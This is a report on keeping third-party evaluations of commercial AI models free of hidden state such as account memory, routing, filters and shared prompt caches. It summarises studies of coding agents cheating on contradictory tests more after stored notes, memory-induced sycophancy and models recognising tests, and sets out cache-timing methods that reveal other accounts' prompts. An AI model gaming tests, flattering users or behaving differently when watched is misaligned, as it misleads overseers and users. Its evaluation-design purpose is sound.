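# Clean-slate conditions for third-party evaluations of commercial AI models

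## What a fresh session is and where earlier use can persist

Third-party evaluation of AI models is testing by people or organizations outside the company that offers the model, such as academics, government institutes, benchmarking firms, and auditors working under a contract or a law. Most of them reach a commercial model as customers do, through a website or an API, because the company keeps the model on its own machines. In this report, the provider is the company that serves the model to customers, whether or not it trained the model, and the evaluator is the outside tester.

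An evaluator typically sends hundreds or thousands of test prompts and treats each one as a separate trial. This only works if every trial begins in a fresh session, meaning a new conversation or request that the provider presents as having no history. It is hard for the evaluator to confirm that there is no history, because they see little beyond the prompt they send and the text they get back. The provider's system can hold hidden state, which is anything it stores or decides outside the visible prompt and settings that can change the response or its timing.

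### From the account to the logs

There are roughly seven things to keep track of between a prompt and its answer: the account, the text the product adds, routing, safety filters, a cache, the model and the logs. The order differs between providers, and some stages run more than once. For example, filters often check both the prompt and the answer.

A provider first has to identify the customer's account so that it knows whom to bill. A person logs in, and a program sends a secret key that belongs to an organisation. The account can also determine what the customer gets. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a documentation page for developers, access and model behaviour in its reviewed programme for security work depend on the approved organisation and project, and a model alias can resolve differently depending on what OpenAI has approved. Two evaluators who type the same model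 name may therefore reach different models.

Next, the product puts its own text around the prompt. The best-known piece is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts one at the start of every conversation in its apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to that text do not apply to the API, the interface through which programs call the model. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version that covers some chats with web search turned off. A consumer product may also insert account memory at this point, in the form of stored facts or past conversations. This is the most direct way for earlier use to enter a new session, since the model reads the memory as part of its input.

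Routing is the provider's choice of which server or model handles a request. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity and what the user explicitly asked for. Once a user reached the usage limits, smaller "mini" models handled the remaining requests. Heavy testing in the morning could therefore change which model answered in the afternoon.

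Safety filters are classifiers, separate from the main model, that look for dangerous requests or answers. An evaluator who counts refusals needs to know whether the filter or the main model refused. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a field in the response marks a filter's refusal, and a developer can ask for an automatic retry on another Claude model. For about an hour after a retry, the system keeps a record, within that organisation, of which model served the conversation and sends later turns directly to that model. The response still identifies the model that answered.

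Filters can also respond to an account's earlier activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly crosses high risk thresholds with GPT-5 gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions "enhanced safety filters", which temporarily make detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies. These measures are reasonable protections against misuse, but they are awkward for safety evaluators, whose job is to send the prompts that trigger them.

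The prompt cache stores computation for text the system has already processed, so a later prompt with the same beginning gets a faster response. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it serves requests. The model itself therefore retains nothing from one request to the next, and anything that persists is stored in the surrounding system.

The last place earlier use can persist is the provider's logs. OpenAI saves API responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and that limit does not apply to stored conversations. A log changes later answers only if something uses it. Account memory and account-level filters need some record to work from, and a provider could also use logs to recognise an evaluator's traffic later. If a provider trains on its customers' prompts, test questions could end up in a later model's training data. OpenAI says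 it does not train on API data without explicit consent.

### A chat product and a bare API call

A consumer chatbot app sends the model its own system prompt and any memory the account has built up, along with the user's message. An API call can include much less. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, which means that the program sends the full conversation with each request. The model has no trace of any earlier turns the program leaves out. The developer can also write the earlier assistant messages instead of using Claude's actual replies.

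OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, but it also offers ways to carry context between requests. One parameter links a request to a previous response, and a separate conversation object can keep its contents across sessions and devices. Anthropic has a similar beta feature, message threads, which stores the conversation on the server. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

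For most purposes, the freshest session available to an outsider is an API call that contains everything the model is meant to know and uses none of the options that link it to earlier calls. Such a call avoids account memory and the chat app's system prompt. However, it is "stateless" only with respect to the text of the conversation. The API key still identifies the organisation to the router and to any filter that keeps a count across calls.

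### The clean-slate condition

The requirement that evaluators want met can be put in one line. Let x be the visible prompt, including any system prompt and earlier turns that the evaluator sends, and let s be the settings, such as the model name, the tools and the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). Let h be everything the account has done before, a the identity of whoever holds it, and y the response. The clean-slate condition is that, for every h and every a,

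P(y | x, s, h, a) = P(y | x, s)

The equation means that, for a given prompt and settings, the distribution of responses doesn't depend on the account's history or who holds it. Isolation is the technical separation that makes this true. Both sides of the equation must be compared at the same point in time, because a provider may update a model for everyone overnight, which changes both sides together.

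The condition is stated in terms of distributions because a model normally draws each word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same account can get different answers to the same prompt. Benchmark scores vary for the same reason. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. On a test that small, a six-point gap between a new account and a heavily used one would be weak evidence that the accounts are treated differently. Matching outputs are also weak evidence that they are treated alike, since two accounts can agree on fifty easy questions and differ on the one prompt that triggers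 a filter.

Timing needs its own condition, with response time in place of y. A provider can satisfy the equation for text but not for time, because a cached prompt comes back faster and OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer from a suspect user while it runs extra checks. This wouldn't matter for many tests. But Epoch AI's comparison of providers used a default timeout of ten minutes and, after up to three retries, scored errors as failures. Under such rules, a slow enough answer counts as wrong. Response times can also reveal what other people have recently sent.

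When the text condition fails, the effect on a safety score can be large. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of harmless maintenance jobs in which a test was out of date and updating it was the correct repair. The agents kept notes. The researchers then loaded the notes into fresh sessions and set 348 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of the tasks without notes and on 74% with notes from ten earlier sessions. An evaluator who ran the same maintenance jobs before the cheating test, with memory left on, could therefore report about 260 cheats instead of about 100, and nothing in the test prompts would explain the difference. The notes barely affected another model, Claude Fable 5, so they would also distort a comparison between the two.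 Liang and colleagues loaded the notes automatically every time, which probably exposes a model to them more than a product that retrieves memories selectively would. However, *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used selective retrieval on older models and found that harmless memories raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%.

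### Why a response might depend on the account

The equation can fail for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

Accidental carry-over is an unintended effect of one test on a later test that was meant to be independent, as with Monday's maintenance notes. Evaluators fix it with technical measures such as separate accounts, deleted files, and a memory setting that is actually off. With deliberate personalization, the provider wants the answer to depend on h because users like personalized answers, and it will often disclose this and supply a setting to turn it off. Selective treatment of evaluators means that the provider recognises testers and serves them differently, perhaps with a stronger model or specially tuned filters. There is no setting to turn this off, so the evaluator must be anonymous or have proof of what is running that does not rely on the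 provider's word.

A deliberate policy can also cause accidental carry-over between sessions. In June 2026 an OpenAI help page explained that, for two of its GPT-5.6 models, a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that looked risky could trigger additional checks on every request from the account, including requests on other subjects. OpenAI planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so that activity in one could affect the other. The policy was aimed at misuse, but an evaluator who spent one session on dangerous biology could then get slower answers, and possibly blocked ones, in a session on something harmless. By the end of July the page, now titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer contained the account-level explanation, so it is unclear whether OpenAI dropped the mechanism or only the description.

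Special access programmes are another mixed case. OpenAI openly offers approved researchers access with fewer restrictions. An evaluator who uses it completes more of the test set, but the resulting score is for a service that the general public does not have.

All of these look alike in the data. A statistical comparison of two accounts can show that their responses differ, but not whether anyone intended the difference.

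### When the prompt gives the test away

A model may also recognize a test from the prompt alone, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Isolation does not prevent this, because the cue is in x. The model can behave differently on anything that looks like a test while the equation still holds for every account.

Models' ability to tell evaluations from real use is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each closed-source family did best, so today's even newer models are probably no worse at it. However, part of the signal came from which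 model had written the real-use transcripts, a bias that Li and colleagues measured and partly corrected. They also asked the models outright, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think of it unprompted, or may think of it and act no differently.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested shifted its safety-relevant behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it suspected a test, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the rate of such remarks made its evaluations unreliable. The remedies differ from isolation and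 mainly involve making test material more realistic.

The clean-slate condition has a related gap on the provider's side. A router that recognised questions from a public benchmark and sent them to a better model would still meet the condition, because it would treat every account identically. Using separate accounts therefore doesn't help against this, though private test questions do.

### Testing a model or testing a product

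A clean slate is the right condition for questions about the model, such as whether one version is safer than the last, which of two models is better at biology, or whether another laboratory can reproduce a result. Answering these questions requires trials that differ only in what the evaluator chose to vary.

A fresh session is the wrong condition for some questions about the product. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot through an API with a blank account and no system prompt. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared API calls with the accounts of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users and found that people get different answers in their own accounts. An evaluation of whether a chatbot stays safe for a lonely teenager after three months of daily conversation has to include those three months.

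Even so, an evaluator who tests with a realistic history needs to know what is in it. Liang and colleagues could attribute the extra cheating to memory because they ran the same tasks with no memory, with the raw transcript of the earlier sessions, and with the agent's own notes. This made the history part of x, which they could read and vary, instead of leaving it hidden in h. Doing this is easy over an API, because the evaluator writes the earlier turns. In a consumer app, the evaluator usually has to build a history by using the account for days or weeks, and no two accounts will end up with exactly the same one.

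## Account memory and personalization in consumer chatbots

When a chatbot brings up something from last month, the product has added text to the prompt, since the model itself retains nothing between requests. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark of how models misuse stored memories, write the input as

p = [M ‖ q]

where q is the user's new question, M is the set of stored statements about the user, and the double bar joins the two texts. The user types q and usually sees only q. For a clean slate, M has to be empty.

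### How a memory reaches a new chat

If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian and opens a new chat in June to ask for dinner ideas, the chatbot can use that fact only if the product saved it in March. ChatGPT has two ways of saving such facts, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older one keeps a list of separate items that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT chose to keep. The newer one continually updates a broader summary. Claude saves individual topics during the conversation, so the next chat can use them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini generates "personalized insights" from the chats in the user's activity log, a process that Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers only briefly.

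Chatbots with memory differ in how they add stored information to a new conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues, relying on system prompts that users have extracted, describe the usual method as adding a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. OpenAI describes a more selective method in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, where ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it does with custom instructions. According to OpenAI's main article on memory, ChatGPT does not search the history for every response. Claude on a paid plan can also search old chats when the user asks, and the search appears in the conversation with links to the original chats.

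A fixed block of memories is at least the same in every trial, but selective retrieval may add a memory to question 12 and not to question 13 because of one word in question 12.

Other material can enter a chat even if the product has saved no memories. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, such as a request for short answers, that apply to every chat. Gemini and Claude have equivalents. Profile data can also enter, even if the user never typed it into a chat. ChatGPT may use the account name if its chat-history setting is on. Google always collects a location for Gemini, by default the general area of the IP address or the home or work address in the Google account. It also collects the device type, operating system and settings, but its notice doesn't specify which of these reach the model. ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on Gmail and other apps if the user connects them.

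Memory can also affect answers indirectly. ChatGPT may use a remembered diet or location to word a web search, and the model then reads different results than it would for the same question without that memory.

### What the off switches leave on

An ordinary new chat in these products is often personalized. Anthropic turns memory on by default for personal plans. Google began extending past-chat personalization to free users worldwide in February 2026 (9to5Google, *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, 2026). Google's Canadian announcement, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, describes the setting as on by default. The default may differ in the EU and UK, where Google lists Memory among the features that rely on the user's consent.

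All three companies offer some kind of temporary chat. The modes are less alike than their names suggest, going by OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, together with Google's privacy notice:

| Mode | What it blocks | What can still affect the answer | How long the provider keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, set to "Unpersonalized" | Memory, custom instructions, plugins | Safety notes from earlier chats, in rare cases | Up to 30 days |
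| Claude incognito chat | Account memory | Profile preferences and custom styles | 30 days by default |
| Gemini temporary chat | Personalized responses, custom assistants ("Gems"), some connected apps | General location, up to 24 hours of chat | 72 hours |

The "Unpersonalized" setting matters because ChatGPT also offers a "Personalized" temporary chat, which uses existing memories but saves no new ones. OpenAI had earlier promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats "won't use memory". Readers can therefore no longer tell whether memory was on if a methods section mentions only "temporary chats".

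Claude's incognito mode still applies saved preferences, so an evaluator who once set a preference for short answers will carry it into every incognito chat. Anthropic's page on the mode also doesn't state whether Claude can search older chats from an incognito one, so turning off chat search for the whole account is safer. For Gemini, Google keeps temporary chats partly so that it can respond "using the last 24 hours of your chat as context". This probably means the current chat, but the wording doesn't rule out others.

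ChatGPT's safety notes are the hardest of these to avoid, since no personalization setting turns them off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short notes about earlier conversations that suggested a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, its score for answering safely rose by 52% where the danger was to others and by 39% where it was to the user.

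That is probably good for users, but it complicates testing. Suppose an evaluator sends a hundred self-harm prompts from one account, each in a new chat. The later answers may be more careful than a new user would get, and the evaluator would overrate the product's safety for new users. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, which are also common subjects of safety tests.

Deleting a chat does not remove everything a chatbot can draw on about the user. In both ChatGPT and Claude, any memory saved from the chat remains until the user deletes it separately. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future mentions but keeps the source. Google says that a Gemini user who has connected an app such as Gmail has to both delete the chat and disconnect the app, because Gemini may otherwise find the same fact in whichever one remains. Deletions can also take time to propagate,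 according to OpenAI, and Google warns that a change in a connected app may not affect Gemini until days later. An evaluator who starts testing an hour after deleting everything may therefore still get responses influenced by the old data.

Turning memory off for a while also has different effects in different products. If a Claude user pauses memory, Claude never adds chats from that period to memory, although they stay in the history and Claude can still search them. ChatGPT, by contrast, may create memories from any chats that remain in the history once the user turns Memory back on. If an evaluator alternates between memory-off and memory-on tests on one ChatGPT account, information from the memory-off tests could therefore carry over into the memory-on tests.

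### What 800 people's own accounts showed

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much this changes answers. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a paid-study site. The participants were split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers back into a survey. They were told to start a new chat for each prompt. The ChatGPT users first checked that memory was on.

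Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, usually five at a time, on subjects such as films, haircuts, restaurants and credit cards. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. The researchers picked benchmark questions on which the models already gave varying answers, so those four questions can't show how often personalization would change the answer to a typical benchmark question.

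For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models that participants were using in the apps. They then took 100 answers to each recommendation question from each group, or up to 500 recommendations, and measured how varied these were. One measure was the number of different recommendations, and another was how often the five most popular ones came up. The third was Shannon entropy,

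H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all the recommendations that go to option i. If every answer lists the same five options, H is ln 5, or about 1.61. If all 500 recommendations are different, H is ln 500, or about 6.21.

Real accounts produced more varied answers than the API on all nine questions and by all three measures. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of API answers and 35% of answers from real accounts, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. On one MMLU question, the real accounts produced all four possible answers, while the API runs did not.

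Wang and colleagues simulated a field test of a whole benchmark because a real one would have cost too much. They ran 514 MMLU questions through the API for ten simulated users at a time, placing a stranger's chat log before each question for some users and a short invented profile for others. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated plain runs, by an amount comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user scored below every plain run. However, a stranger's chat log adds irrelevant text as well as personalization, and the paper cites evidence that models do worse on benchmarks after several turns of conversation.

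### Personalization, chance and the app itself

The drop from 93% to 35% for Tesla is too large to be due to chance. The API runs used a temperature of 1, so they already include ordinary sampling variation.

Separating personalization from the effect of the app is much harder. The participants' questions went through the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, with each app's own system prompt and settings and perhaps the user's location. The API calls had none of this. The study had no comparison group asking the same questions in the same apps from empty accounts, so it shows that a real user's chat differs from a bare API call, but not how much of the difference comes from the user's history. The answers about restaurants, for example, could vary with location alone.

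Another problem is that each person asked each question only once. If an app's system prompt made it name Tesla 35% of the time for everybody, with no personalization at all, the study would have found 35%. It would have found the same figure if personalization were extreme, with about a third of users always getting Tesla because of their histories and the rest never getting it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to put the same question to the same account several times, in separate chats, and compare the variation within accounts with the variation between them.

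The survey asked ChatGPT users how many memories their account held, from none to five or more. Comparing accounts with no memories to those with five or more would be a rough substitute for the missing group. The paper does not include that comparison, but the researchers released their anonymized data, so others may be able to run it.

The field data also have some flaws. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished. The researchers checked 50 of the chat links participants submitted. Of the 32 that were usable, 4 contained earlier conversation despite the instruction to start afresh. Such mistakes could make the answers vary more for reasons unrelated to memory. On the other hand, the survey asked people to log in "if you have an account", so a few may have answered without one, which would make personalization look smaller than it is.

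Personalization probably explains part of the gap, but the study provides no way to estimate how much. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, files and email, so the effect could well be larger than it was at the time of the study.

### What planted memories can show

Pulipaka and colleagues instead wrote the memories themselves. Each of their 500 test cases pairs a question with 4 to 16 invented memories, ten on average. The researchers put the memories as plain text in a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's and sent the prompts to 18 models through APIs, so the test involved no consumer accounts.

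In 200 of the cases, memories from one part of the user's life are likely to intrude on a question about another. For example, one user asks for good deep-sea documentaries, and the memories include a near-drowning and a fear of deep water. Models warned the user about the phobia. In another 200 cases, the memories contain the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question calls for an objective answer. The model fails if it shifts its answer towards the belief, which the researchers call memory-induced sycophancy. The other 100 cases test whether models use a memory when it is helpful.

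The median failure rate across the 18 models was 53% on the cross-domain cases and 97.8% on the sycophancy cases (97% in the abstract). GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on both, at 4% and 59%.

These figures are worse than what a user would see in a single answer, because each model answered each question three times and one bad answer counted as a failure. With one try per case, the medians are 28% and about 87%. The AI model that graded the answers was also somewhat strict. In a check on 52 cross-domain cases, a human annotator judged that about a third of the answers it had marked as failures were acceptable.

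The cases are also designed to be hard. An automated search produced variations on the memories and questions and favoured those that made three target models fail. The researchers then tested the best candidates on other models and had people remove the unnatural ones. The benchmark includes 200 of the 875 cross-domain candidates.

Even so, the memories clearly cause most of the sycophancy. Replacing the memories in 50 cases with random ones from other cases lowered failure rates from between 59% and 100%, depending on the model, to between 6% and 42%. Five models tested separately with no memories still had an average failure rate of about 30%. Some of this is ordinary agreeableness, but some may be coincidence, because the grader could still see the user's beliefs and might have marked an answer down for happening to match them.

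A benchmark with planted memories is good evidence of what a model does with a given set of memories, because everything else stays fixed, every model gets the same cases, and other people can rerun it. It is weak evidence of how often users of a real product run into the problem, because it skips the steps that determine which memories the model receives. For instance, PersistBench uses memories about health, religion and politics, which Claude does not store by default.

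Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments show how much the selection step matters. They tried a filter that let a memory through only if its text was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average cross-domain failures fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures in cases where memory was helpful rose from 20% to 97%. Outsiders don't know how strict the filters in ChatGPT or Gemini are, and a provider could change them at any time without renaming the model.

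The paper seems to go too far in describing its sycophancy cases as approximating the risk in deployment. A search picked these cases because they cause failures, and the paper has no data on how often such combinations of memory and question occur in real accounts.

### What to ask a provider for

An evaluator who wants a clean slate in a consumer app should ask for a mode that turns off everything account-specific: memory, chat search, custom instructions, connected apps, and profile data such as name and location. None of the three temporary modes is documented as doing all of this. Until one does, the best substitute is probably a new, empty account used in temporary mode from a fixed network location. An API call is a simpler way to test the model rather than the app, though stored conversations and files can carry information over there too. A provider may reasonably refuse to switch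 off safety notes, but it could tell the evaluator when it has used one.

The evaluator should also ask for a readable list of everything the product added to the prompt for each response. Users currently see only part of this information. Claude's settings list every topic it remembers, but not what went into a particular answer. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out, and that the list of sources below an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Gemini users can ask the chatbot whether it used past chats, but the model generates that reply too, so it could be wrong. A complete record would contain the system prompt, memories, retrieved passages, instructions and profile data in the order the model read them. Providers may not want to publish all of this, but they could show it to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. If the test accounts have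 invented histories, the record would not expose any real user's private data.

Evaluators should run the memory-on test separately and report its results separately. Wang and colleagues want providers to give researchers anonymized or synthetic profiles that resemble those of real users. An evaluator could load each profile into several accounts, ask every question several times per account, and do the same with empty accounts in the same app. This would supply the comparison that the 2025 study lacked. With the record of added text, the evaluator could also see which memories the model had received when its answer changed.

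## Prompt caches and batches on shared servers

A prompt cache mostly changes how soon an answer starts, unlike account memory, which changes the text the model reads. But if several customers share a cache, one of them can time responses to find out whether another has recently sent a particular text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep test questions secret.

### Reusing the opening of a prompt

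A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token i with the keys of all the tokens up to i, and uses the results to weight an average of their values:

outputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

Here vⱼ is the value of token j, and the weight wᵢⱼ is larger when the query of token i better matches the key of token j. Because the sum stops at i, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The keys and values for a prompt's first 2,000 tokens are therefore the same whatever follows them. The server can save them and reuse them for the next prompt that starts with the same 2,000 tokens, which engineers call a cache hit. The match has to be exact from the first token, so changing a date at the top of the system prompt prevents a cache hit.

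A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce its first token, and a cache hit lets it skip most of that work. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching reduces time to first token by up to 80%. A hit doesn't speed up the rest of the answer, which the model still generates one token at a time.

In principle, caching should not change the answer, because the server loads the numbers it would otherwise have computed. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the response is identical to the one without caching. OpenAI likewise says caching has no effect on how the model generates its output.

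In at least one measured case, a cache hit seems to have slightly changed a model's output. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, sent the same text 25 times in a row to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. In one run, six responses arrived in under 0.04 seconds, while most of the others took around 0.09 seconds. All six contained the same list, which differed from the usual one by roughly 0.0001 to 0.00001 in each number. The researchers suspect that OpenAI was storing keys and values at a lower precision. They did not test whether cache hits change a chatbot's answers. A difference this small would probably matter only where two words are almost equally likely to come next.

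A semantic cache is much worse for an evaluator than a prompt cache. It stores finished answers and returns an old one when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier question, which is useful for a help desk that gets the same question in fifty wordings. If an evaluator sends twenty rewordings of a dangerous request to measure how often the model refuses, the cache could return the first refusal for the other nineteen, which would never reach the model. The clean-slate condition then fails outright, because the response depends on what someone asked earlier. The caching documents from OpenAI and Anthropic describe only exact matching of prompt openings, but any company that builds a service on top of a model can add a semantic cache.

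### The Stanford timing audit

Gu and colleagues at Stanford University wanted to know which providers cached prompts and who shared each cache. They could not look inside the servers, so they relied on response times.

Their prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. To produce a cache miss, they sent a new random prompt. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so nothing useful could already be in the cache. To produce a hit, they sent a prompt between one and 25 times from one account (the "victim"), then sent a prompt with the same opening from a second account (the "attacker"). They limited each answer to one token, which made the total response time equal to the time to first token.

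They collected 250 times from each procedure, in random order. If the provider had no cache, both sets would come from the same distribution. To check this they used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of responses from the hit procedure that arrived within time t, F_miss(t) is the same share for the miss procedure, and D is the largest lead of F_hit over F_miss at any t. They required a p-value below 10⁻⁸. With 250 response times from each procedure, p is approximately exp(−250 D²), so D must be at least about 0.27, a lead of 27 percentage points. When they ran several versions of a test, they used an even stricter threshold. Such strict thresholds make a false alarm very unlikely, but they can miss weak effects.

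To find out who shared a cache, they changed who played the victim and who played the attacker. There were four rounds, and a provider went on to the next only if the previous one had detected caching:

| Round | Victim and attacker | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same user | Identical |
| 2 | Same user | First 95% the same |
| 3 | Two users in one organization | First 95% the same |
| 4 | Users in different organizations | First 95% the same |

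A provider that passes round 3 but not round 4 has a cache for each organization, and one that passes round 4 has a global cache. When a provider had no organizations, the researchers skipped round 3 and used two unrelated users in round 4.

Tests of 17 providers in September and early October 2024 detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache across all users: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organization, as its documentation stated.

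The OpenAI result depended on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the test gave p-values as low as 10⁻³⁴ between users in one organization and no lower than 0.20 between organizations. Only the embedding model had a global cache, and the test detected it only after the victim had sent the prompt 25 times, so an auditor who had sent it once or five times would have missed the cache. Gu and colleagues take the need for repetition as a sign that OpenAI spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

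Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

I trust the positive results more than the negative ones. DeepSeek had a cache at the time, and its responses included a count of the tokens read from it, yet the timing test found no difference (p = 0.75). Others among the nine providers without a detection may have had caches whose hits were no faster when measured from California. The audit also covered only the cheapest recent chat model at each provider that sold its own models, and a small Llama model at most of the rest.

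An attacker can use a shared cache to check whether someone has recently sent a text that the attacker already has. Gu and colleagues tried to read an unknown prompt one token at a time, but they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each guess the attacker sends also enters the cache and spoils later measurements. For an evaluator, the realistic risk is that someone who already has a copy of a confidential test could check whether the evaluator is running it that week.

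### How a gateway can undo a provider's isolation

Many developers use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers through a single account and pays the providers itself. If the gateway uses its own credentials for all its customers, a provider that keeps one cache per organization will treat them as one organization.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether this happens. In November and December 2025, Fahey adapted the Stanford method to one model from each of three providers (OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks). He reached each provider directly, through OpenRouter in its default mode, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. On every route he ran the test once with a single account and once with two. Each of the 18 combinations had 250 pairs of hits and misses, with 4,096-token prompts that shared their first 3,891 tokens. He alternated hits and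 misses so that a busy hour would affect both equally. Besides timing, he used the cached-token counts that some providers include in their responses.

Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI did not share a cache between accounts that called them directly, but all three did to some extent through OpenRouter's default mode. Groq reported cached tokens for every cross-account probe, OpenAI reported a hit for 4.8% of them, and Fireworks showed a clear timing difference (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵). The sharing disappeared when the two customers used their own provider keys.

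The OpenAI figure does not meet Fahey's own rule for a detection, which required hits on more than half of the probes. I think he is right to count it anyway, because two random prompts will never share thousands of tokens by accident. The rate may be low because most probes reached machines that did not hold the cached prompt. The paper also has a small discrepancy in the p-values for the direct cross-account tests. The text gives a range of 0.13 to 0.69, but the results table lists 0.0083 for Groq. None of these values is near the threshold, and Groq reported no cached tokens in that test.

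Fahey's comparison can't quite prove that the shared credentials are to blame. A customer who switches to their own key may also get different capacity, scheduling and servers. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tried to separate these factors. Their basic test has four requests. Alice sends a long random prompt, Bob sends the same prompt, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated prompt. If h stands for some positive number of cached tokens, the four counts have the following meanings:

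- 0, h, h, 0: Bob read from a cache entry that Alice created.
- 0, 0, h, 0: Alice could reuse her own entry and Bob could not, so the accounts are separate on this route.
- 0, 0, 0, 0: the cache never worked, and the test is inconclusive.

The third request is needed to interpret a negative result. If an evaluator checks only that Bob gets zero cached tokens, the cause could be that the prompt was too short to cache, the entry had expired, or the request went to another machine.

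With this test, Sun and colleagues repeated Fahey's comparison on one OpenRouter route. Accounts could read each other's cache entries in all five trials with default credentials and in none of five with separate keys. They then tested a provider directly, randomly varying the credential and a separate cache label. Two customers with the same credential and label could read each other's entries in all five trials. Changing either one prevented this in all five. The samples are tiny, but the results were fully consistent, and the direct test is better evidence about the cause than the OpenRouter comparison.

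The problem persisted into August 2026. Of 28 popular proprietary models on OpenRouter, 12 allowed cache reads between accounts on at least one route. One did not on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. Sun and colleagues also set up five open-source gateways with one shared credential, and all five exposed customers to each other with both OpenAI and Anthropic models. On another route, they recovered a planted eight-token secret they had not seen. This is more than the Stanford group achieved, but it is still far from reading an arbitrary prompt because they had limited each token to four possible words.

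A gateway can fix this by giving every customer a separate account or workspace at the provider, although Anthropic caps an organization at 100 workspaces. Alternatively, it can attach a label derived from the customer's login to each request, but the label has to stay unchanged through every retry, fallback and onward relay. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a second gateway overwrote the label, and customers could read each other's entries again. An evaluator can avoid the problem by going to the provider directly, or by using their own provider key if they need the gateway.

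### What providers now document, and what to ask for

Documentation from late 2026 is much more specific than what was available to the Stanford group. The table is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and Google's *Context caching*, which covers the Gemini API for developers.

| Service | Who shares a cache | How long entries last | How to avoid caching |
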